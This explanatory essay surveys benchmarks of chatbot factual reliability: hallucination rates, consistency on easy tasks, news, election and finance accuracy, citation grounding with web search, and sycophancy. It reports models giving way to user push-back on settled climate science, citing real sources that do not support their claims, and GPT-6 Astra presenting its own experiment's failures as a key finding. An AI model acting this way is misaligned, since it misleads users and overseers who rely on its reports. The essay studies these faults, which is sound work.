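A model that cannot look anything up has to rely on what it learned in training. To measure this knowledge, Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, put 6,000 questions to 36 models in *AA-Omniscience* (2025). The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An AI program wrote them from authoritative sources, revised or removed the ambiguous ones, and tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

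One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, and if it replies that it is not certain, the question counts as not attempted. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the answers because it agreed with human graders better than three other models did.

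Artificial Analysis turns these four counts into three measures:

- Accuracy is the number of correct answers as a share of all questions.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. It runs from −100 to 100.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, which means incorrect answers, partly correct answers and refusals together.

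In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new version of its test without the questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference, about 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate, the share of those that it got wrong, is 12 divided by 21, or roughly 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.

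This is a big improvement on November 2025, when only three of the 36 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by never answering. The leader then, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8, with 36% of its answers right and about 31% wrong. Fable 5.2 has more than doubled the share of right answers and cut the share of wrong ones by more than half, even though the easiest questions have since been removed.

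Memorised answers do not seem to explain the gain, because models do no better on the questions Artificial Analysis publishes than on those it keeps private. Across 86 models, the average net score was 0.2 points lower on the published questions.

### What a hallucination rate counts

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate on the new version, at 4%. That rate and Fable 5.2's 57% both leave out every question the model got right, so neither is the share of the model's answers that are false.

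The table shows how much the hallucination rate can differ from the number of wrong answers. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the accuracy, net scores and hallucination rates that Artificial Analysis published. Every column except the last gives a share of all questions.

| Model and year of test | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
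| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the four models, yet it gave more wrong answers than right ones. Its rate is low because it declined most of the questions it could not answer. Fable 5.2 gave far fewer wrong answers than either of the older Claude models, but its rate is higher because it answered so many questions correctly that few were left to decline. The two versions of the test have different questions, so the comparison between years is rough, but a slightly harder set would not reverse the result.

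Carbon gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all questions, and it would reach that figure only if it got nothing right. If it got 60% of the questions right, it would be wrong on 4% of the remaining 40%, or 1.6% of all questions. If it got only 20% right, it would be wrong on 3.2% of all questions, and about one in seven of the answers it gave would be false. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%, which is another sign that a low rate reflects declining to answer at least as much as knowledge.

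Per hundred questions, Fable 5.2 gives at least a dozen more right answers than Carbon but also about eight or more extra wrong ones, so the two suit different users. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the three highest net scores (67, 65 and 64), so Carbon's net score can be at most 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, Carbon can have got no more than about two-thirds of the questions right.

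Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each error. Under the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed, that penalty suits someone willing to act on anything more likely true than false, while someone who needs 90% confidence should subtract nine points. With the nine-point penalty, Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than a program that never answers, while Carbon would score above zero if it got more than about 27% of the questions right. Fable 5.2 might do better if the instructions stated the larger penalty, since it could then decline more often. As things stand, Fable 5.2 is the better choice for people who can check its answers, though Carbon may be better for those who can't.

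### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Few people ask a chatbot about specialist subjects such as coal coke, so how often it gets simple things wrong matters more to ordinary users. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on tasks that most people would find easy. In one task, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

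The test has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. The prompts in a family are close variants, so a model that can do the task should succeed on all of them. Kelly and colleagues score each family by two rules. The lenient rule requires only one success, while the strict rule requires success on every try at every prompt in the family.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right. Under the lenient rule they all scored 100%, so each could solve every family. Under the strict rule their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%.

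Most of this fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of being right four times in a row is 0.98⁴, or about 92%. At 96% the chance is about 85%. The strict score is therefore mainly the same small error rate expressed differently, but it is closer to what a regular user experiences. Someone who asks the 98% model fifty such questions has about a 36% chance of getting no wrong answers.

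Weaker models look much worse by this standard. One solved nearly every family at least once but solved fewer than one in five every time. A user who got one good answer from it would have learned very little about what to expect next time.

Even so, 2% to 4% probably overstates how often the best models fail on easy questions. The team wanted failures that would be surprising. They wrote new prompts based on the kinds of mistakes people had posted on social media, and kept a prompt only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. A random sample of easy questions would include many that no recent model ever gets wrong.

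Errors in reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text and symbols. A traveller is less likely to get a wrong answer by typing a question about liquids than by photographing a shelf of bottles and asking which can go in hand luggage.

### News and public information

News is harder to test, because the facts change and an answer can mislead without containing a false sentence. The cases of the wrong pope and the misleading weather figures come from a study that the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published in October 2025. Earlier research by the BBC alone had found inaccuracies in AI assistants' answers about the news, and the broadcasters wanted to know whether the assistants had improved and whether the problem went beyond one organisation. The study covered 14 languages, and the EBU concluded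 that AI routinely misrepresented the news in every language, country and assistant tested.

Two more recent studies looked at elections, though neither repeated the broadcasters' method. In May 2026 Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported the results of asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only about 36% contained a factual error. More than half of the answers must therefore have failed on bias or sourcing alone, and reasonable graders disagree more about those than about dates and names.

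The other study appeared just before the American midterm elections. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 voter guides written by leading chatbots. The chatbots got basic information wrong at rates as high as 48%. That is the worst rate in the review, not the average, but it is alarming for a guide that someone might take to the polling station.

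The British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested chatbots in two ways in 2026 and formed quite different impressions from each. In August, it described asking them about fake images and false claims then spreading online (Full Fact, 2026). Several models repeated the misinformation, in some cases after the charity had published an article about it. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports dozens of major errors in that trial.

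The charity then began asking leading models the same questions every day. The report on the first ten weeks, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, came out in October. It covers 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Fact-checkers marked the answers by hand against five criteria:

- Factuality covers whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
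- Transparency covers whether the chatbot names good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness covers whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that it may be out of date.
- Consistency covers whether the answer stays the same from day to day and when the wording of the question changes.
- Civic responsibility covers whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

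The models gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions. On some of the most sensitive subjects, such as voter ID and asylum, none of them repeated the central piece of misinformation. This is encouraging, because a lot of false material circulates on both subjects.

The mistakes followed a pattern. Some chatbots gave an old figure or policy as the current one. Several gave one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK, when England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. The chatbots were also inconsistent about naming their sources. In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent with each other, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

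Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 1,540 answers from each model. That is enough to show whether a model contradicts itself, which a test that asks each question once cannot do. The answers are much less useful for estimating how often chatbots are wrong in general, because they cover only 22 subjects. A model that misunderstands one subject can repeat the same error seventy times.

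### Incomplete financial answers

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) tested 18 versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot on 121 personal finance questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn asked each question five times and marked more than 10,000 answers (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). The headline figures leave out one retired model, and the other 17 failed 57% of the time on average.

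| Models or questions | Failed answers |
|---|---|
| All current models | 57% |
| Free models | 63% |
| Paid models | 49% |
| Best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning | 39% |
| Easiest questions, all models | 46% |
| Hardest questions, all models | 88% |

The hardest questions had several parts, involved interacting tax rules and required precise calculations. Even Claude Opus 5 failed 67% of them. The easiest questions covered general financial knowledge and required no calculation, so a 46% failure rate on them looks surprisingly high.

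The marking scheme explains much of the failure rate. To pass, an answer had to include every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required. If a question has ten required items and a model has an independent 95% chance of getting each one right, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time, close to the best model's actual pass rate of 61%.

Omissions were the most common reason for failing. Randall reports that 18.4% of failures came from leaving out a required figure, limit or deadline, and another 37.1% from other kinds of incompleteness. Together these come to about 32% of all answers. Invented rules made up 6.1% of failures, or about 3.5% of all answers, and outdated guidance about 1.3%. Users would therefore see answers with something missing more often than answers with something made up, which a headline that chatbots are wrong most of the time doesn't make clear.

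An omission can still be expensive. Someone who follows otherwise good pension advice but misses a deadline the answer did not mention may lose more than someone who is told a slightly wrong rate. The strict standard makes sense for people who will act on the answer alone, but it is too harsh for those who want an overview before reading the official guidance or seeing an adviser. There is also reason to look closely at the marking scheme, because Saturn wrote it and has a commercial interest. The company sells AI software to financial advisers, whose clients might otherwise turn to a free chatbot.

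The British consumer organisation Which? marked financial answers more leniently than Saturn did. It put 15 common money questions to five free AI tools and gave each answer up to 20 points for each of accuracy, honesty, usefulness, clarity and ethical responsibility. An answer that leaves out one deadline fails under Saturn's scheme, but under this one it loses a few points and can still get a good mark.

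Researchers can also test advice by estimating what would happen to people who followed it, rather than by checking individual statements. MIT's Sloan business school describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers put these to GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the finances of people who followed the replies from age 22 to 89. The advice worked less well when there were shocks such as unemployment, and it let investment portfolios drift when they should have been rebalanced. More structured prompts improved the advice, though it still involved too little rebalancing. Advice can have these faults without containing a false statement, so a test of factual accuracy could miss them.

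### Why the figures differ so much

Testers rarely choose questions to match what people usually ask. Artificial Analysis removes easy questions because they no longer separate good models from bad ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on ten false claims in the news, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. That result measures how chatbots handle known falsehoods, so the 28% rate does not apply to questions about train times or recipes.

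The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, ran a test closer to everyday use, with more than 22,000 questions and answers generated from the government website gov.uk. It tested 11 models on the accuracy and length of their answers and how often they declined to answer. It found that both small and large models could answer the questions, but their performance varied widely, with long tails of poor answers that undermine trust.

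Error rates also depend on whether a model can look things up. Neither Artificial Analysis nor Kelly and colleagues let models use search or other tools, because they want to measure the model itself. But many people use chatbots that can search, and a search might well turn up the heating value of coal coke. Fable 5.2's 12% is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model would be wrong with web search. The quality of the sources matters too. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The models struggled, but giving them selected evidence could help.

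Long answers also score worse than short ones when a single error counts as a failure. Forum AI found at least one factual error in about 36% of answers about elections and counted those answers as inaccurate. If each answer made ten separate claims and the errors were independent, a 36% failure rate would mean that 4.4% of the claims were wrong. With twenty claims per answer, it would be 2.2%. The 36% matters to someone who reads the whole answer, but the rate per claim is more useful to someone who wants one fact from it.

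Finally, graders apply different standards. A program can reliably mark an answer such as "24.8" because there is only one right answer. In the PolitiFact test, a model had to pick one of six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", and choosing the label next to the right one was a different sort of mistake from calling a fabrication true. Grading medical answers takes even more judgement. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a study of 250 answers from five chatbots. Open-ended questions produced 40 highly problematic answers and 51 unproblematic ones, a worse result than expected if the type of question made no difference. "Problematic" is a wider category than "false", and another panel of experts might have classified some answers differently. The chatbots' confidence is easier to establish, since they declined to answer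 only twice in 250 attempts and seldom added a caveat.

Full Fact's audit is the closest of these tests to the case of the traveller with the shampoo, because it includes British rules that have changed or that differ from place to place. Full Fact found that chatbots tend to make mistakes on exactly these rules, which is more useful for the traveller to know than how often the best model fails on questions for experts.

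## Whether web search and citations make answers trustworthy

The tests with coal coke and coffee mugs did not allow web search, which makes a great difference on short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% of the SimpleQA questions correctly from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-thinking got 95.1% with web search. GPT-5-thinking is the stronger model, so search does not explain the whole gap. SimpleQA's designers estimate that about 3% of the test is faulty, which leaves almost no room for a better score.

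Anyone who has the right answer can check a short reply, but a longer one may contain dozens of claims, each followed by a link. The links look equally reassuring whether or not the linked pages support the claims.

### How a search-backed answer comes together

An AI research tool searches for sources, reads them and writes a report with citations. A chatbot with search does the same on a smaller scale, sometimes with a single search. Both take five steps, and the answer to the traveller's question about shampoo can go wrong at any of them.

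The language model first turns the question into a sensible search query, such as "Heathrow liquid limit 2026". But the pages it finds may not cover the airport for the return flight. Then the answer will probably leave out that flight, even if the system does everything else carefully.

A search engine then returns a ranked list of pages, usually with a few lines from each. A highly ranked page can be out of date, such as an early 2024 article on London City Airport's short-lived two-litre limit for liquids.

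Next, the software opens some of the pages. If they are long, it may cut them into passages and give the model only the ones that best match the question. The model can then receive a passage that gives a two-litre limit without the sentence above it that named the airport. Some files do not open. Fan and colleagues found that models could not open PDFs directly from the links their searches returned, which is a serious handicap when the source is a research paper.

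The model then writes the answer. It can depart from the passages, and its training still affects every word. ChatGPT, for example, named the wrong pope even after finding the right one.

Finally, the system attaches the citations. In some systems, the model adds each one as it writes. Others match finished sentences to sources afterwards, so a link points to possible support for a sentence, which may not be where the sentence came from. A single link at the end of a paragraph may support only one of several claims in it.

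Small failure rates add up. If each of five steps goes right 95% of the time, and a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, the whole process goes right about 77% of the time. A research tool repeats this process many times for one report, so it has more chances both to detect that two pages disagree and to build on an early mistake.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

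A citation lacks reference grounding if the cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it. It lacks content grounding if the source does not support what the answer claims.

The *HalluHard* website illustrates the difference with a conversation in which a user asks for a straightforward way to test for hallucinations. The model suggests SimpleQA, cites the 2024 paper that introduced it, and describes it as a set of challenging questions on diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference passes because the paper exists and the model gives the right authors and year, but the content fails because SimpleQA's designers required questions whose answers would not change over time. Someone who followed this suggestion to check whether a chatbot keeps up with airport rules would be using a test that deliberately excludes questions about changing rules.

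Most of that sentence about SimpleQA is accurate, which makes the error easy to miss. A reader who clicked the link and saw the expected title would probably feel reassured. An invented source is much easier to catch, because a search for its title finds nothing.

Web search and citations don't guarantee that an answer is true. If an answer gives Heathrow's liquid limit as 100 ml and links to a 2025 article with the same figure, the source supports the answer, but the figure has been wrong since January 2026. Models also sometimes state a fact correctly but link to a page that doesn't mention it.

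### How HalluHard checks citations

Fan and colleagues built their test, HalluHard, to measure both kinds of failure in long answers. It has 950 opening questions, which experts in each field reviewed: 250 each on law, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Most of the legal questions come from Magesh and colleagues' study of commercial AI legal research tools. One legal question describes a mechanic on trial for assaulting a nurse, and asks whether a witness may testify that the mechanic had talked the night before about leaving for a distant city.

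The research questions draw on papers published up to 2023, so that the papers could have been in the models' training data. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations, and the other half had only 5 to 30. The medical questions come from guidelines that were public before 2023, such as those of NICE, which issues clinical guidance in England.

After the first answer, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one at a time, so each conversation contains three answers. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

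An automatic checker then extracts atomic claims from the answers, meaning single statements it can check separately, along with the source cited for each. For each claim, it runs up to five rounds of searching, with five results per round, and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round it can open a couple of web pages and a PDF. It keeps the most relevant text, about 1,500 words, and a language model uses this to decide whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. If the evidence is inconclusive, the checker passes the claim to a model that can run its own searches. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

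SAFE, an older and widely used checker, relied on the few lines of a page that a search engine shows in its results. Those lines seldom include a table or a footnote, so SAFE could reject a claim that the full page supported.

Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the checker searches them for software packages, functions and installation commands that do not exist. If it finds even one, it counts the whole answer as a hallucination.

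Fan and colleagues also compared the checker with people. Two postgraduate students marked more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
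| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

The checker is therefore very good at detecting whether a source exists, but somewhat worse than a person at determining whether the source supports a claim. It beat the OpenAI model on content by about four claims, too few to be sure that it is better. The students marked no legal or medical claims, so the checker's accuracy in those fields is less certain.

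### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models from late 2025 with and without web search. They left out Google's models with search because the checker could not open the links those models returned. The table gives hallucination rates in percent. For law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of checked claims that failed, out of up to 1,500 claims per field. For programming, it is the share of 600 answers that failed.

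| Field | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

With search, Opus 4.5 had the lowest average rate of the systems tested, about 30%, which was half its rate without search. The effect of search varied by field. It cut Opus's rate by almost two-thirds in research and medicine, but by only about a quarter in law. GPT-5.2's legal answers and Opus's programming answers got slightly worse with search, though chance could explain either change. A test of only legal questions could therefore make search seem much less helpful than a test of only medical ones.

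These percentages can include true statements, because a sentence counts as a hallucination if its source paper does not support it. The questions are also deliberately hard. On LongFact, an older test whose topics the web covers thoroughly, OpenAI's GPT-5 models got down to a hallucination rate of about 1% without web search.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues published separate failure rates for references and content. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall failure rate gives the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them.

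| Model | Source supports the claim | Real source, no support | Source missing or misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 24.7% | 47.2% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 47.4% | 46.2% | 6.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 45.4% | 38.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 70.4% | 22.6% | 7.0% |

Search eliminated most of the missing sources. It also raised the share of supported claims, substantially so for Opus. But nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real source that did not support them, almost the same share as without search.

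The errors that remained with search were harder to spot. A reader can discover a missing or misidentified source by looking up the title, but with search the share of failed claims that had this problem fell from 37% to 12% for GPT-5.2 and from 46% to 24% for Opus. A reader who judged these systems by whether their references exist would have trusted the versions with search far too much.

Fan and colleagues suggest that the two models differed partly because they chose different sources. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often found research papers, many of them PDFs it could not open. This makes the comparison a little unfair to GPT. An encyclopedia article is easy to cite accurately, but the original paper may be the better source, and the test gives no credit for choosing it.

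The checker also makes mistakes, and it disagreed with the students on about 12% of content judgements. If it errs equally often on good and bad claims, Opus's true content failure rate would be about 23%, not the measured 29.5%. GPT-5.2's rate of 51.6% would hardly change, because wrongly passed and wrongly failed claims cancel out when the rate is near 50%. So the checker may well have overstated the failure rate of Opus, the best system, but its mistakes did not create the gap between the two models.

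### Later answers and obscure subjects

In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. Each time a model answers, it processes the whole conversation so far, including its own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models were building on their earlier errors.

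That is probably part of the explanation, but most of the bad references did not reappear. A follow-up question may also be harder than the first, since it often asks for detail that the first answer skipped. To separate the two causes, testers could ask the same follow-up questions after a corrected first answer. In programming conversations, the rate fell over time. They tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing a single function, which gave the model less opportunity to make things up.

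Reasoning longer before answering had mixed effects. On the legal questions, without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus stayed at about 45% at every setting. Models that reasoned longer also wrote more detailed answers and cited more sources, which gave them more chances to make mistakes.

Fan and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions to find out when models decline to answer. Some questions concerned artworks and papers that did not exist, and others concerned real but obscure ones, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries. The models were more likely to abstain on the invented items than on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that an obscure painting leaves just enough trace in the training text to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none.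 If they are right, someone who tests a chatbot by asking about a made-up book will overestimate how well it handles rare ones.

Both models that Fan and colleagues tested with search are about a year old, and newer ones almost certainly do better. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, thinks its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, and he did not audit the model's citations, but it fits the large gains that Artificial Analysis measured. The 30% figure is therefore not a good estimate for today's best systems. The difference between the two kinds of failure will probably last longer, because a system can use a title alone to confirm that a paper exists but has to read the paper to find out what it supports.

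### Giving a model the right evidence

If search fails because a system does not find or open the right page, models should do much better when given the right text. The PolitiFact study led by Matthew DeVerna and described by the Stanford Cyber Policy Center tested this on 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. It used more than 6,000 claims from 18 years of work by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation.

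The researchers scored how well the models predicted PolitiFact's six ratings using macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, F1 combines the share of the model's predictions of that rating that were correct with the share of claims PolitiFact gave that rating that the model identified. Macro F1 averages the six scores equally, so a model cannot do well by getting only the common ratings right. If all six ratings were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.17.

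Without search, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3, so some did no better than guessing. Models with advanced reasoning gained only 0.06 on average. Search moderately improved the scores of OpenAI's models, which often cited PolitiFact itself. Google's models rarely produced relevant citations. The researchers point out that the benefit of search depends on how a system words its queries, which sources it puts first and how it uses what it finds.

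They then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave the models the most relevant summaries along with each claim. Scores more than tripled on average, and the best combination's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90.

The summaries came from the same articles that justified the ratings, so the models were close to being given the answers. The result shows that the models could use a good source once they had it, but not that they could rate a claim no fact-checker had examined. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is access to the right information rather than reasoning.

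The Stanford and HalluHard results both fit the idea that a model is much more reliable when its input includes the passage that settles the question. This could explain why the HalluHard models misreported sources they had correctly identified. They often had only a link to a PDF, while the Stanford models had a short summary of the relevant facts.

For the traveller, the equivalent would be a chatbot that answers from a single up-to-date list of every airport's liquid rules. Curated evidence like this is expensive because someone has to keep it current, cover many subjects and deal with conflicting sources. It also won't include anything about a rumour that started this morning. Most of the claims in the Stanford study were older than the test, so the models might do worse on breaking news.

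The researchers also looked at which outlets the searching models cited. NewsGuard rated nearly 99% of them as generally credible, but that rating applies to the outlet, and a model can link to a reputable news agency for a claim the agency never made. The sources leaned to the political left overall, even after PolitiFact was excluded. The researchers could not tell whether this came from the models, the search software or the range of material available online.

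Search also helped on Google's own benchmark of factual accuracy, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The article cautions that newsrooms work with messier material and under time pressure, and that Google's model leads a test Google designed. Google kept some of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train models for them.

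### Research reports that get the facts right

A report can reach a bad conclusion even when every citation supports the claim it is attached to. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standard it uses for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it.

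The models could suggest promising research directions, but they had more trouble designing experiments that someone could carry out. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

Checking that claim against the experiment's records would not expose the mistake, because 22% of the runs did produce nothing. If the models under test got 90% of the completed runs right, counting the cut-off runs as failures would lower their score to about 70%, and a reader would conclude that they failed three times as often as they did. To catch this, the reader has to ask why those runs produced nothing, which a citation does not prompt them to do.

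Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although those two models lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Epoch's standards partly reflect its house style. It marked Fable 5.1 down for a cluttered chart that another organisation might have accepted, but a faulty experiment is a problem at any organisation.

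The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. Epoch dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. A research tool should likewise be more dependable when asked for a table of British airports' liquid limits, with a link for each, than when asked whether the airports were right to change them.

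### What a citation is good for

A citation makes a claim easier to check. Without one, a traveller who doubts the two-litre limit has to find a suitable page and decide whether to believe it. With a link to Heathrow's website, she only has to see whether the page gives that figure and applies to her flight. This benefit is modest, but it remains even when the system is unreliable, because anyone who reads the linked page can see if it doesn't support the claim.

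Checking still takes time. The two students who marked HalluHard's claims needed around ten hours for about 120 of them, or up to five minutes each, partly because they had to understand the papers first. At that rate, checking a research report with a hundred claims would take a full working day. Few readers will do that, and most never open the sources. Citations let them check just the two or three claims they mean to act on.

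The value of citations depends on what someone bases their trust on. If they rely on a system's track record, citations help only when they come with more accurate answers, and GPT-5.2's results show that references can improve faster than the claims attached to them. Citations are useful even when the answer is wrong for someone who wants outside checks. In the Munich case, the court could open the law firm's article that Google's AI Overview had cited and see that it did not mention the publisher.

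## Whether models bend the truth towards their users or their makers

A research report can cite a genuine source for every claim and still favour one side by including some facts and leaving out others. With an AI system, the slant can come from the text the model learned from, the ratings developers used to train it, or choices made by the company that runs it.

Some opinions appear in training text much more often than others, and a model that learns to predict this text will tend to reproduce the common ones, even if nobody intended it to. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* describes a study in which researchers asked four chatbots about nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently favored small policy changes over radical ones, put more responsibility on governments than on businesses or investors, and largely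 ignored indigenous and local knowledge. The training text is a likely cause, though raters who like moderate answers could have had the same effect.

Ratings can favour agreement even when most well-informed raters prefer the truth. Suppose a user wrongly insists that every British airport has dropped the 100 ml limit, and raters compare a reply that agrees with her to one that corrects her. Three in ten raters know the rules, and 90% of them choose the correction, compared with only 30% of the rest. The correction then wins 48% of the comparisons (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3), so training on these ratings makes the model slightly more likely to agree with her. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues showed that assistants trained on human feedback tend to agree with views a user has stated.

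The company also decides which data to train on, what to tell the raters, which websites the search tool favours and what goes into the system prompt. An airport shop could instruct its chatbot to recommend buying shampoo after security, and the chatbot might then never mention that Heathrow allows containers of up to two litres through security. Changing what a model has learned takes more training, but an edit to the system prompt affects every new conversation immediately.

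### Giving way to users

UNESCO and University College London published a study of AI and climate information in November 2026. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the study covered up to 33 models, nine sets of climate and environmental data, 13 languages and 656 questions about policy. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right. Climate scientists judged some of the longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work, according to *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026).

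The researchers then challenged 15 models on answers they had got right. As Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) explains, the challenges began with simple disagreement, then added claims of expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and about eight in ten of the reversals came at the first sign of disagreement.

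If reversals account for the whole fall in accuracy, the first objection lowered it by about 26 points and the later ones together lowered it by about 7. The 80% figure should therefore not be read as the share of correct answers that a single objection overturned. A model that started at 90% would still have had more than half of its answers right at the end. The drop is still bad, because a user who only says "I don't think that's right" has given the model no new information about carbon dioxide.

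A model should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, though. Suppose users object to half of a model's wrong answers and to 5% of its right ones. On a subject where the model is right 90% of the time, a thousand answers will draw 50 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones, so an objection is a good reason to look again. On a settled fact that the model gets right 999 times in a thousand, only about one objection in a hundred will be justified. A traveller who told a chatbot in January 2026 that Heathrow had dropped its 100 ml limit was correct, and a model without web search should not have insisted otherwise. The models in the UNESCO study gave up settled science, which is much less likely to have changed than an airport rule.

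Another part of the study tested the models without any pressure. The researchers asked whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. The models averaged 33.8%, while random guessing among the three options would score 33.3%. On the effect of a single policy, such as a tax on coal, the best results reached 94.5%, according to InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026). Comparing the best results with an average exaggerates the difference, but an average no better than guessing is still poor. A model with no sound basis for its answer also has little basis for keeping that answer when the user disagrees.

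Researchers at the University of Arizona tested seven models in long conversations. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm misinformation after a user had repeated it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven did worse on obscure topics. Some alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement, a fault the researchers call "reverberation", so the user's final answer depended on when they stopped asking. DeepSeek-R1 appeared the most persuadable, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic replies. Four models corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. Giving way to a user and accepting a correction can look much the same, so developers who train a model not to give way risk making it worse at accepting corrections.

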